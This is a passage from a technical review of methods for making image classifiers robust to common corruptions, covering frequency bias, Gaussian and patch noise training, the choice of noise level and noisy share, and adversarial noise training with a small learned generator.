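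The networks' initial weights may explain the disagreement. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues trained from random weights, so the first layer developed under noise. Jang and colleagues started with filters that were already trained, and their training set included low-frequency noise, which a low-pass filter would not remove. Fine-tuned networks may therefore keep more fine detail than networks trained on noise from scratch. This could be one reason Rusak and colleagues' fine-tuned ResNet-50 lost so little clean accuracy, though neither study tested that network.

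### Training on noise with the spectrum of fog

If white noise teaches a network to tolerate high frequencies, low-frequency noise might teach it to tolerate fog. Yin and colleagues measured the typical strength of fog at every frequency and generated random noise to match:

$$\sum_{i,j} z_{i,j}\,U_{i,j},\qquad z_{i,j}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2)$$

Each $\sigma_{i,j}$ comes from the fog corruption, so this "fog noise" has the same average strength as fog at every frequency. A CIFAR-10 network trained on this noise was tested on the benchmark's fog.

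| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Trained on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

Training on fog noise made the network less accurate at every severity, and its average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 75.5%, only a few points above that of the network trained on white noise. Yet its heat map showed that it had become less sensitive to low-frequency patterns, as intended. Reducing a network's sensitivity to the frequencies in a corruption is evidently not enough to make it robust to that corruption.

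Yin and colleagues suggest the cause is that most of a natural image's energy is at low frequencies, so a network can ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones. Their filtering experiments support this, since accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than high ones. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, also argue, from theory and experiments, that a network's sensitivity to different frequencies follows from the frequency distribution of natural images.

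The asymmetry explains why learning to ignore low frequencies hurts performance, but not why a network that had become less sensitive to them did worse on fog in particular. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, point to differences between fog and fog noise that the spectrum does not capture. Fog's spatial structure depends on how its wave patterns line up, while fog noise combines the same patterns at random. Real fog also lightens a picture and lowers its contrast, but fog noise is as likely to darken an area as to lighten it. The heat map cannot show these differences because each test behind it uses only one pattern.

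Jang and colleagues' experiments show that low-frequency noise can still be useful for training. They used phase-scrambled noise, which has the spectrum of natural images but no recognisable content. Training on either phase-scrambled or white noise improved accuracy on that type of noise but not on the other. The network trained on phase-scrambled noise also classified high-pass images better and low-pass images somewhat worse, as the frequency explanation predicts. A network trained on both types of noise became robust to both and kept its accuracy on low-pass images.

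### Combining networks with different biases

Despite the fog-noise result, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, found that training can improve robustness to low-frequency corruptions when it changes the contrast of the images instead of adding noise. They started with a network trained with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of each picture. Fine-tuning it on contrast changes improved accuracy on fog, frost and brightness without increasing the clean error. It also helped with some noise corruptions but reduced accuracy on blur. Changing the contrast keeps the picture's structure intact, whereas low-frequency noise covers that structure with random shapes. Fog also lowers contrast, so part of the improvement probably comes from training on a similar corruption.

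Saikia and colleagues then combined two specialised networks by averaging their predictions. They trained the low-frequency specialist on contrast changes and the high-frequency specialist on Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur. They also added a penalty to the high-frequency specialist's loss, based on the total variation of the first layer's output maps. Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between each value and its neighbours to the right and below, so the penalty favours smooth maps. Even without noise in training, the penalty improved results on high-frequency corruptions but worsened results on fog, contrast and clean images. Imposing smoothness directly on the first layer therefore produces the same trade-off as noise training.

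The table gives results for ResNet-18 networks, all trained with AugMix, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Corruption error here is the plain average error over the 15 corruptions.

| Networks | Clean error | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| One, AugMix only | 11.8% | 40.9% |
| One, fine-tuned on contrast | 11.8% | 39.1% |
| One, fine-tuned on noise and blur | 13.2% | 32.5% |
| Two, AugMix only | 10.9% | 39.1% |
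| Two, each trained on noise, blur and contrast | 11.0% | 29.0% |
| Two specialists, no smoothness penalty | 11.4% | 28.4% |
| Two specialists, penalty on the high-frequency one | 11.7% | 25.9% |

The final combination reduced the corruption error by 13.2 points compared with the pair trained only with AugMix. Most of this reduction, 10.1 points, came from training both networks on noise, blur and contrast. Dividing these distortions between two specialists gained only another 0.6, and the smoothness penalty added 2.5. Saikia and colleagues did not apply the penalty to the unspecialised pair, so the table does not show whether it needs specialists to work.

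On the full ImageNet-C benchmark, with ResNet-50 networks and stronger augmentation, the specialists reached an mCE of 47.9%, compared with 51.9% for an ordinary pair. Their clean error was also lower, at 22.7% compared with 24.0%. The benchmark includes Gaussian noise and contrast, so the mCE scores overstate robustness to unfamiliar corruptions. The method also doubles the computation needed to classify an image.

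### Whether low-frequency reliance causes robustness

Li and colleagues used hybrid images to measure which frequencies a network relies on. Each hybrid combines the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of another from a different class. They varied the cutoff frequency between the two until the network was equally likely to choose either label. A lower cutoff at that point means the network relies more on low frequencies. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all the networks trained to resist corruptions or adversarial attacks relied more on low frequencies than ordinary networks did.

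When Li and colleagues placed increasingly wide blurring filters in front of networks, accuracy on corrupted images first rose and then fell, so more reliance on low frequencies was not always better. Most of the CIFAR-10 networks had about the accuracy this curve predicts from their frequency preference. The networks trained specifically against common corruptions did not, so something besides frequency preference must affect their accuracy. *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022) likewise links heavy reliance on low frequencies with poor results on fog and contrast. Its brain-inspired networks used both low and middle frequencies and handled these corruptions better than adversarially trained networks.

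In a larger comparison, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) tested 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. It measured low-frequency bias as accuracy on low-pass images divided by clean accuracy. Across all 48 networks, this bias had no meaningful correlation with robustness to non-adversarial corruptions. More low-frequency bias went with less robustness among adversarially trained networks and somewhat more among the others. Some ability to use high frequencies was associated with better results on corrupted images, although the benefit levelled off.

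Correlations of this kind may also not be causal. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied networks trained to match human brain activity. The more these networks relied on a band of 28 to 56 cycles per image, the better they resisted adversarial attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But training other networks to rely on that band lowered their resistance. Training networks to rely on very low frequencies raised resistance only slightly, even though it changed their frequency preference far more than matching brain activity had. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), networks trained on low-pass images had no resistance to a standard attack.

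These two studies show that a robust network's preference for certain frequencies can be a by-product of its training, but neither tested noise-trained networks on common corruptions. The filter experiments give more direct evidence about noise training, and they support a causal role for frequency preference mainly in the gains on blur and the losses on fog and contrast.

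## Choosing the noise level and the share of noisy images

Training on Gaussian noise requires choosing the noise level σ and the noisy share, the fraction of training images that receive noise. Either choice can change accuracy on corrupted images by several points, and a noise level that works well on one dataset can do harm on another.

### The sweep on ImageNet

Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 at noise levels from σ = 0.08 to 0.7, leaving half of every batch clean. Corruption accuracy peaked at about σ = 0.5, above the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (σ = 0.38). They also fine-tuned copies with σ drawn at random for each image from a set of levels. The table compares the best single level with a mixture of the five levels that ImageNet-C uses.

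| Test images | Ordinary | Five levels mixed | σ = 0.5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 67% | 58% |
| Impulse noise | 24% | 64% | 57% |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 43% | 47% |
| Glass blur | 27% | 33% | 38% |
| Zoom blur | 36% | 37% | 42% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| Non-noise accuracy | 42.3% | 45.2% | 47.1% |
| All 15 corruptions | 39.2% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Clean images | 76.1% | 76.1% | 75.9% |

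The mixture's advantage on noise is expected, since it contains exactly the noise levels used in the test. Rusak and colleagues conclude that mixing levels is unnecessary and reduces robustness to corruptions other than noise. But the mixture's noise was also much weaker, with an average σ of 0.20. Weaker noise hides less fine detail, so it does less to make the network rely on larger shapes, which could explain part of the difference on blur.

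Rusak and colleagues chose σ = 0.5 by its score on ImageNet-C, which they also used to report their results. Chance is very unlikely to explain the ranking of noise levels, because the benchmark contains 75 versions of each of 50,000 photographs. The more serious concern is that 0.5 may suit these particular corruptions and severities better than others.

Kireev and colleagues checked whether tuning on the benchmark's held-out corruptions instead would change the outcome for three forms of worst-case adversarial training on two datasets. Tuning on them led to the same training strength in five of the six cases, and to a different strength with the same final accuracy in the sixth. They did not repeat the check for Gaussian noise training, where it would be less informative because the held-out corruptions include speckle noise.

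### What clipping does at σ = 0.5

At σ = 0.5, clipping turns many pixel values fully dark or fully bright. For a pixel value $x$, the probability of this is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{x}{\sigma}\right)+\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1-x}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. A mid-grey value of 0.5 is exactly one standard deviation from both limits, so the probability is about 32%. The table gives this share for other noise levels, along with the standard deviation that remains after clipping.

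| σ before clipping | Mid-grey values that become 0 or 1 | Standard deviation after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.5% | 0.18 |
| 0.26 | 5% | 0.25 |
| 0.38 | 19% | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 48% | 0.40 |

The best training level is therefore less extreme than it looks. Going from 0.38 to 0.5 raises σ by almost a third, but the noise in a mid-grey area grows by only about 13%. The number of black and white pixels changes more, which suggests that training at σ = 0.5 might also prepare a network for impulse noise. The strongest impulse noise in ImageNet-C replaces 27% of the values, and the next step in Cohen and Gilmore's extended scale replaces 40%.

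Gaussian and impulse noise also have a similar average effect. Wiemann and colleagues show that impulse noise with replacement probability $p$ moves a value $x$ by $p(\tfrac12-x)$ on average, which pulls every pixel towards mid-grey and lowers the contrast. Their formula for Gaussian noise has no such shift because it leaves out clipping. With clipping, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 raises a dark value of 0.2 to 0.30 on average, as does impulse noise that replaces about 35% of the values.

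Unlike Gaussian noise, impulse noise either erases a value completely or leaves it intact. Under Gaussian noise, a value of 0.2 is about six times as likely to become black as white, so even clipped pixels retain some information about the original image.

The accuracy results only weakly support the conjecture. The network trained at σ = 0.5 was 1 point less accurate on impulse noise than on Gaussian noise, while the network trained on mixed levels was 3 points less accurate. But the mixed-level network was 7 points more accurate on impulse noise than the σ = 0.5 network, although its training noise clipped only about 5% of mid-grey values on average. Extreme pixels are evidently not necessary for good results on impulse noise, and training at the noise strengths used in the test probably matters more.

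### Two recipes for InceptionV3

Ford et al. and Rusak et al. each trained an InceptionV3 with Gaussian noise of σ up to 0.4, but obtained very different benefits. The supplement to Rusak et al., *Appendix to Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions*, compares the two on the JPEG files of ImageNet-C. In the table, the arrows point from each team's ordinary network to its noise-trained one, and the group averages are calculated from the scores for single corruptions.

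| | Ford and colleagues | Rusak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | Already trained on ImageNet |
| Noisy share | Every image | Half of each batch |
| Noise level | Random, from 0 to 0.4 | Always 0.4 |
| Corruption accuracy | 38.8% → 42.7% | 41.6% → 49.5% |
| Noise group | 35.2% → 38.9% | 40.3% → 59.9% |
| Non-noise accuracy | 39.4% → 43.4% | 42.0% → 46.9% |
| Clean images | 75.9% → 74.2% | 77.2% → 78.1% |

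Ford and colleagues' overall averages leave out Gaussian noise, but including it would lower both by about 0.2 points. The second recipe raised corruption accuracy by 7.9 points, about twice the first recipe's 3.9. Almost all of the difference comes from the noise group, since the gains on the other 12 corruptions were 4.9 and 4.0 points.

At least three other factors differed besides those in the first rows of the table. The total amount of training differed because Rusak and colleagues added noisy epochs to a network that had already finished its normal training. The optimiser settings also differed. The two ordinary networks shared an architecture, but Rusak and colleagues' was 19 points better on pixelation and 10 points worse on fog.

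Other experiments help separate these factors. Rusak and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with noise from random weights for 120 epochs. They report that it did worse than the fine-tuned one, which suggests that the starting weights matter, but they give no scores. The random noise levels probably did not cause Ford and colleagues' poor results on noise, because the ResNet-50 trained on mixed levels did better on noise than the one trained on a single level. The clean half of each batch could also matter, and Kireev and colleagues tested the share of noisy images more directly.

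The effect on clean accuracy also differed. In Ford and colleagues' recipe, clean accuracy fell as the maximum σ increased, from 75.9% without noise to 75.2% at 0.2, 74.2% at 0.4 and 72.4% at 0.8. Fine-tuning at σ = 0.4 raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points, perhaps partly because of the extra training. Raising σ from 0.4 to 0.5 increased the fine-tuned network's accuracy on corrupted images a little further, to 50.2%.

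### σ-overfitting

Kireev and colleagues measured the loss of two classifiers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with Gaussian noise between σ = 0 and 0.1. As expected, an ordinary network's loss was lowest on clean images and rose as the noise got stronger. A network trained with σ = 0.05 on every image had its lowest loss slightly below 0.05, with higher losses for stronger noise and for weaker noise, including clean images.

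Kireev and colleagues call this σ-overfitting, meaning that the network has adapted to the strength of the training noise as well as its type. Training at a fixed σ does not directly minimize the loss on weaker noise, but leaving half of each batch clean also trains the network at σ = 0.

The table shows how the share of noisy images affected the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks trained from random weights on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

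| Dataset | Noisy share | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 92.5% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 93.2% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | None | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | 100% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | 50% | 83.8% | 55.2% |

On CIFAR-10, adding noise to 50% of the training images gave higher accuracy on both clean and corrupted images than adding it to all of them, even though the best σ was twice as high at 50%. The advantage was largest on corruptions that leave an image free of grain. Accuracy rose from 72.0% to 82.2% on motion blur and from 76.0% to 85.2% on zoom blur, but hardly changed on snow, frost and brightness. A network trained only on noisy images may do poorly on blurred ones because they lack the grain present in all its training images.

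Networks trained with noise on half the images were also better calibrated. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.6 points for the ordinary network, 13.2 after training with noise on every image and 9.1 after training with noise on half.

The ImageNet-100 comparison is harder to interpret. When every training image had noise added, the lowest of the ten levels tried, σ = 0.001, gave the best result. That is only a quarter of one brightness step on the usual 256-step scale, so this network trained on practically clean images. Kireev and colleagues attribute its 0.8-point loss in corruption accuracy to σ-overfitting, but a difference this small could also be chance variation between training runs. The nine stronger levels did even worse.

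Keeping half the training images clean does not remove the problem. On ImageNet-100, the loss of a network trained this way rose with the noise level up to σ = 0.2, then fell. It was about 1.6 times as high at σ = 0.2 as at σ = 0.45. The network was weaker at intermediate noise levels, where most of the benchmark's noise lies, than on clean or very noisy images.

Rusak and colleagues measured how much noise it takes to cause a mistake, and the results fit this pattern. For the ResNet-50 trained at σ = 0.5, the median length of that noise was only 74.8, although its training noise averaged 135 in length after clipping. For the network trained on the five mixed levels, the median was 130.1, even though its σ never exceeded 0.38. Mixing levels therefore covers the range between clean and very noisy images, which training at a single strong level misses. Missing that range would also explain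 why the σ = 0.5 network scored 9 points lower on the benchmark's Gaussian noise.

### How few noisy images are enough

*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, a January 2026 study from the German Aerospace Center, covers nine shares of noisy images from 0% to 100% and three levels of Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and repeated every combination ten times. Rusak and colleagues did not vary the share of noisy images, and Kireev and colleagues compared only 50% and 100% for Gaussian noise.

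Adding noise to only 5% of the training images gave most of the improvement on noisy test images, and the gains levelled off at about 10%. Accuracy on clean images stayed fairly stable at σ = 0.1 whatever the share of noisy images, but at σ = 0.3 and 0.5 it declined as the share grew, though a small share lowered it only a little.

The same was true of salt-and-pepper noise. When the noise replaced 20% of the pixels, a network trained without noise was about 25% accurate. When 10 to 20% of the training images were noisy, accuracy rose to roughly 91%, close to the level on clean images.

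However, the researchers tested each network only on clean images and on the exact noise it had trained on, at the same strength. These tests cannot detect σ-overfitting at noise levels between those two points, and they don't measure transfer from Gaussian noise to blur or fog. A network can learn to recognise one specific kind of noisy image from a few thousand examples without becoming less sensitive to fine detail in general. Under the small-noise theory, which is only a rough guide at these levels, training with 10% noisy images would have a fifth of the smoothing effect of training with 50%, so 10% may not be enough for corruptions other than noise.

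Wiemann and colleagues train for one noisy epoch after every five clean ones, so one sixth of the training images are noisy overall. Because the loss jumps when the noise starts, they rescale the gradient of each noisy update to 0.4 times the length of the average gradient in the last clean epoch. Preliminary tests gave similar results for a wide range of intervals and scaling factors. Their networks also improved on corruptions other than noise, so a noisy share well below 50% can be enough for some transfer, at least with this schedule and a pretrained network.

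### Noise in patches

Adding noise to only part of each image also leaves some of the input clean. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues call their version of this Patch Gaussian. For each training image, the program picks a random centre, draws σ uniformly between 0 and a maximum, and adds Gaussian noise inside a square around that centre. The square may extend beyond the edge of the image. A very large square gives ordinary Gaussian noise training, while a small square with very strong noise hides nearly everything inside it, much like Cutout, an established method that blanks out a square.

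On CIFAR-10, the selected square was 25 pixels wide and the maximum σ was 1.0. The noise covered about 40% of an image on average, allowing for squares that extend past the edge. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the width varied at random up to 250 pixels, with the same maximum σ, and the noise covered about 26% of an image on average. Because part of each image stays clean, the network always has some fine detail to learn from, even when the noise is far too strong for training on whole noisy images.

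Gontijo Lopes and colleagues chose their settings without tuning on the corruption benchmarks. They first set a minimum clean accuracy of 96.5% for the CIFAR-10 network below and 76.0% for the ResNet-50. Among the settings that met the minimum, they chose the one that lost the least accuracy under Gaussian noise, averaged over six levels from 0.1 to 1.0. If none did, they chose the one with the highest clean accuracy.

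The next table gives their results. The mCE (lower is better) is relative to the ordinary network on CIFAR-10-C and to AlexNet on the JPEG files of ImageNet-C.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | mCE | mCE without noise group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| | Whole-image noise | 94.1% | 88.7% | 99.5% |
| | Patch Gaussian | 96.6% | 79.7% | 85.8% |
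| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.4% | 75.3% | 76.3% |
| | Whole-image noise | 75.6% | 73.9% | 75.4% |
| | Patch Gaussian | 76.0% | 71.4% | 73.6% |

Patch Gaussian had better scores than whole-image noise in every column. On CIFAR-10 it slightly improved clean accuracy, and on ImageNet it reduced errors on fog, which whole-image noise slightly increased. But it lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by 0.4 points compared with the ordinary network, so some trade-off between clean and corrupted images remained.

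The comparison also puts whole-image noise at somewhat of a disadvantage, because no whole-image setting met the minimum clean accuracy and the selection rule fell back on weak noise, with σ up to 0.1. Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50, fine-tuned with σ = 0.5 over the whole image, had almost the same clean accuracy as the Patch Gaussian network (75.9%) and a much lower mCE of 64%. Its non-noise accuracy was also higher, at 47.1% compared with 43.7%. Patches clearly help when training starts from random weights and every image receives noise, but nobody in these studies tested whether they still help when fine-tuning on half-clean batches.

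### Moving to a new dataset

Sensible defaults for a new dataset are to start from a pretrained network, keep a substantial part of the training images clean and compare several noise levels. The best σ varies too much to copy from one dataset to another. It was about 0.5 on ImageNet and 0.1 on CIFAR-10 with half the images noisy, and Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network did worse than an ordinary one when they raised the maximum σ to 0.4.

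Image size probably explains much of this difference. An ImageNet picture is seven times as wide as a CIFAR-10 picture, so an object covers about 49 times as many pixels. Averaging over blocks of 7 by 7 pixels reduces independent noise by a factor of seven, which turns σ = 0.5 into about 0.07, close to the best levels on CIFAR-10. But on MNIST-C, whose images are only 28 pixels wide, Rusak and colleagues also found the best level near 0.5, which raised average accuracy from 86.9% to 92.4%. Handwritten digits are almost purely black and white, so they stay legible in much stronger noise than small photographs do.

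Practitioners also need to check the scale on which their software adds noise. Image classifiers usually subtract a mean from the pixel values and divide by a standard deviation, which is about 0.225 for ImageNet. Rusak and colleagues add the noise and clip the result before this step. If a program instead adds noise with σ = 0.5 after this step, σ is only about 0.11 on the original pixel scale. Shrinking an image after adding noise also weakens the noise because it averages neighbouring pixels.

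Noise training is worthwhile only if a large enough share of the images in use are corrupted. If it lowers accuracy by $a$ points on clean images and raises it by $b$ points on corrupted ones, it improves overall accuracy once the corrupted share exceeds $a/(a+b)$. Kireev and colleagues' ImageNet-100 network, trained with noise on half the images, lost 2.8 points and gained 7.7, so its threshold is about 27%. For Rusak and colleagues' fine-tuned ResNet-50, the threshold is about 2%, or 4% if none of the corruptions are noise. These thresholds assume that the corruptions resemble the benchmark's. If the main corruption is fog, the gain could be zero or negative, and the training would then not improve overall accuracy at any corrupted share.

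The tuning images should therefore contain the degradations expected in use, and they should be separate from the final test images. If real examples are scarce, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues' rule can be used instead, since it needs only clean images and artificial noise. However, their six test levels start at 0.1, so weaker levels are worth adding. A network that does well on clean images and at its training level can still do poorly at levels in between, and an average over mostly strong noise could hide this.

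## Training against noise learned by a generator

In Gaussian noise training, the experimenter chooses the kind of noise in advance. In adversarial noise training (ANT), a second, very small neural network, the generator, learns the noise that harms the classifier most, though the experimenter still sets the noise's strength. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) first presented the method in a workshop paper, *Increasing the Robustness of DNNs Against Image Corruptions*. Their later conference paper added a version whose noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels.

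### One objective, two opposing networks

Let θ stand for the classifier's weights and φ for the generator's. The two networks work on the same objective in opposite directions:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\text{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\big]$$

The middle expression is the average loss from Gaussian noise training, except that the noise δ comes from the generator's distribution $p_\phi$. Training updates the generator to raise this loss and the classifier to lower it. A constraint keeps the length of the noise, measured after clipping, equal to a constant ε.

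Worst-case adversarial training is also a min-max problem, but its maximum is inside the average over images, so each image gets its own change. The ANT generator receives only random numbers, not the image, so a single noise distribution has to raise the loss across all images. For the same ε, the average loss under the generator's noise can't exceed the worst-case loss.

The noise also differs from a universal adversarial perturbation, which is one fixed pattern that fools a classifier on most pictures and can contain large shapes. ANT draws new noise for every picture and, in its basic version, independently at every pixel position. Rusak and colleagues required this independence because independent Gaussian noise had worked well, whereas worst-case adversarial training, which allows structured patterns, had reduced accuracy on ImageNet-C.

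### The generator

The generator takes three numbers per pixel, drawn from a standard normal distribution. It has four convolutional layers with 1×1 filters, so its output at each pixel depends only on the numbers drawn for that pixel. The first three layers each compute 20 numbers per pixel and set the negative ones to zero (ReLU). The last layer reduces these to three, one for each colour.

All positions share the same weights, so the noise is independent from one position to the next and has the same distribution everywhere. The red, green and blue values at a single position can still depend on each other. For example, a generator can make them equal, which produces grey noise.

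A residual connection adds the generator's Gaussian input to its output. Because the generator's weights start close to zero, its noise is nearly Gaussian at first, so ANT begins much like ordinary Gaussian noise training. The noise then moves away from the Gaussian distribution wherever this raises the classifier's loss.

The generator has only 983 parameters, compared with about 25.6 million in a ResNet-50, but it can produce quite varied noise. If its output is near zero at most positions and very large or very negative at the others, clipping makes the result close to salt-and-pepper noise. The generator cannot reproduce shot or speckle noise exactly, because their strength depends on the pixel's brightness. Rusak and colleagues list such interactions between noise and image as a possible extension.

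### Keeping the noise at a fixed length

Without a limit on strength, the generator could make the noise stronger until nothing of the picture remained. The program therefore rescales every noise array to the same length, 135 on ImageNet. This matches the Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 that had worked best. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has $n=150{,}528$ values, so unclipped noise of this level has a typical length of

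$$\sigma\sqrt n=0.5\times 388=194$$

Clipping shortens the Gaussian noise to a length of about 135. The expected length after clipping is between roughly 131 and 139 for any picture, so fixing the length would change little if the noise stayed Gaussian. Salt-and-pepper noise has the same length when it replaces about 40% of the values in a typical photograph.

Clipping makes the rescaling awkward, because stretching the noise to make up for clipped values causes more values to be clipped. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, found an exact solution. Let η be the stretching factor and $r_i$ the distance that value $i$ can move before it reaches 0 or 1. The squared length after clipping is

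$$\sum_i\min\big(\eta^2\delta_i^2,\;r_i^2\big)$$

Each term increases linearly with $\eta^2$ until it reaches its limit and then stays constant, so the sum is piecewise linear in $\eta^2$. A program can sort the points where the terms reach their limits, find the right segment, and solve for $\eta$.

Suppose a picture had only two values, 0.5 and 0.9, each with noise of 0.3, and the required length was 0.5. Ignoring clipping gives η = 1.18. But clipping limits the second value's rise to 0.1, so the actual length would be 0.37. Solving $0.09\,\eta^2+0.01=0.25$ gives η = 1.63, which raises the first value by 0.49 and the second by 0.1. Earlier software approximated η with a binary search, which is slower and doesn't provide the derivatives needed to train the generator.

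Rusak and colleagues also tried a length that grew with the classifier's accuracy. It brought no improvement, so they kept the fixed one.

### The training loop

The classifier is a ResNet-50 that has already trained on ImageNet. The program fine-tunes it for 80 epochs, repeating these steps:

1. Hold the classifier fixed, add the generator's noise to pictures and adjust the generator's weights to raise the loss.
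2. Assemble a batch in which 50% of the pictures are clean, 30% have noise from the current generator and 20% have noise from randomly chosen earlier versions of it.
3. Hold the generator fixed and adjust the classifier's weights to lower the loss on this batch.
4. At regular intervals, save a copy of the generator for later batches.
5. Every third of an epoch, pause and train a new generator from scratch against the current classifier, then replace the old generator with it.

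The clean half of the batch protects clean accuracy, as in the same group's Gaussian training.

Mixing noise from saved generators into every batch keeps the classifier from forgetting how to handle earlier noise. Without it, the generator might first produce scattered black and white dots, then switch to dense grain once the classifier can handle dots. While adapting to grain, the classifier may lose its tolerance of dots, so the generator can return to them and the cycle can repeat. Reusing old noise this way comes from experience replay in reinforcement learning, where a program stores past experiences and trains on them again.

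New generators address a different problem, which is that a generator improves in small steps and can get stuck with a distribution that no small change makes more harmful, even if a very different one would harm the classifier much more. A new generator starts again from Gaussian noise and may learn a different distribution. Over 80 epochs, the classifier trains against about 240 generators. Rusak and colleagues plotted the learned distributions and found that the generators had converged to different ones. They call replacing the generators crucial but report no scores for training without it.

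### How much noise the classifiers tolerate

To measure robustness to noise, Rusak and colleagues drew noise for each test picture and increased its strength until the classifier gave a wrong label. The table shows the median length of the noise at that point. For the second-to-last column, they trained four new generators against each finished classifier and averaged the results; the standard deviation follows the ± sign.

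| Training | Gaussian noise | Newly learned noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 15.7 ± 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 74.8 | 31.8 ± 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Gaussian, five levels mixed | 130.1 | 24.0 ± 2.2 | 5.4 |
| ANT | 136.7 | 95.4 ± 5.7 | 1.4 |

Learned noise with only 40% of the length of Gaussian noise was equally effective against the ordinary network. Noise of length 15.7 changes a pixel value by about 10 of the usual 256 brightness steps.

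Independent noise can be much more harmful than Gaussian noise of the same length, although uniform noise is not, and the reason is not obvious. Learned noise can reduce the partial cancellation in the first layer's filters by giving a pixel's three colours the same value. But for any one filter, this makes the noise at most √3 (about 1.7) times as effective, which is less than the measured factor of 2.5. The generators probably also concentrated the noise in a few large changes, so that one or two of them dominate a filter's sum. The published measurements do not separate these effects.

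The network trained on a mix of five Gaussian noise levels tolerated nearly as much Gaussian noise as the ANT network, but learned noise less than a fifth as long fooled it. It was even less robust to learned noise than the network trained at σ = 0.5. Its robustness was therefore specific to noise much like that used in training. ANT raised the threshold for learned noise to 95.4, six times that of the ordinary network, which is the clearest evidence that the adversarial part of the training provides robustness that Gaussian noise can't.

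The test favours ANT in one respect, because the new generators have the same design as those used in training. It doesn't measure how the classifier would handle noise that this design cannot produce. Training also did not make the ANT network fully robust to the noise this design can produce. A new generator could still make it mislabel half of the pictures with noise of length 95, well below the 135 used in training.

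ANT also seems to avoid overfitting to σ as the network trained at σ = 0.5 did, although both were trained on noise of about the same length. If most of the learned noise's length comes from a few pixels, the other pixels change only a little, so the classifier would also train on mild noise. This could explain the difference, but nobody has tested it.

### The benefit on ImageNet-C

On common corruptions the advantage is much smaller. The noise-group scores in the next table are averages of rounded results for single corruptions.

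| Training | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | Noise group | Non-noise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 27% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 58% | 47.1% |
| Gaussian, five levels mixed | 76.1% | 49.2% | 65% | 45.2% |
| ANT | 76.0% | 51.1% | 65% | 47.7% |
| ANT without saved generators | 75.7% | 48.9% | 58% | 46.5% |

ANT improved corruption accuracy by 1.7 points over training with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 and lowered the mCE from 64.5% to 62.5%. About three quarters of the gain came from the three noise corruptions. Outside the noise group, accuracy rose from 39% to 43% on reduced contrast and by about 2 points each on frost and brightness. It fell from 42% to 40% on zoom blur and stayed at 44% on fog, below the ordinary network's 46%.

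The 0.6-point gain in accuracy on non-noise corruptions is too small to be reliable, because Rusak and colleagues don't report repeated training runs for these scores and chose the noise strength using the same benchmark.

ANT also improved a second convolutional network, DenseNet121. Its corruption accuracy rose from 42.1% to 50.3% and its non-noise accuracy from 44.0% to 46.8%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. The experiment doesn't show whether learning the noise helped, because there was no Gaussian-trained DenseNet121 for comparison. On MNIST-C, ANT and Gaussian training both reached 92.4%. The best noise length was 10, or about 0.36 per pixel value, which is almost the same relative strength as on ImageNet.

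### How much the adversarial part contributes

ANT's advantage over Gaussian training depends on which noise levels the Gaussian training uses. Compared with training at σ = 0.5, ANT mainly improves accuracy on noise. Compared with training on mixed levels, it does equally well on noise and 2.5 points better on the other corruptions. ANT therefore comes close to the better of the two Gaussian results on both noise and the other corruptions. That is useful, though a better choice of fixed noise might achieve the same.

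Without the saved generators, accuracy on the noise group fell from 65% to 58%, the same as with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, and non-noise accuracy fell slightly below the Gaussian result. The current generator was still learning noise to harm the classifier, so training on such noise is evidently not enough without also using noise from earlier generators. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from varying the noise during training.

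Another experiment varied the number of layers in the generator. The results are in *Appendix to Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions*.

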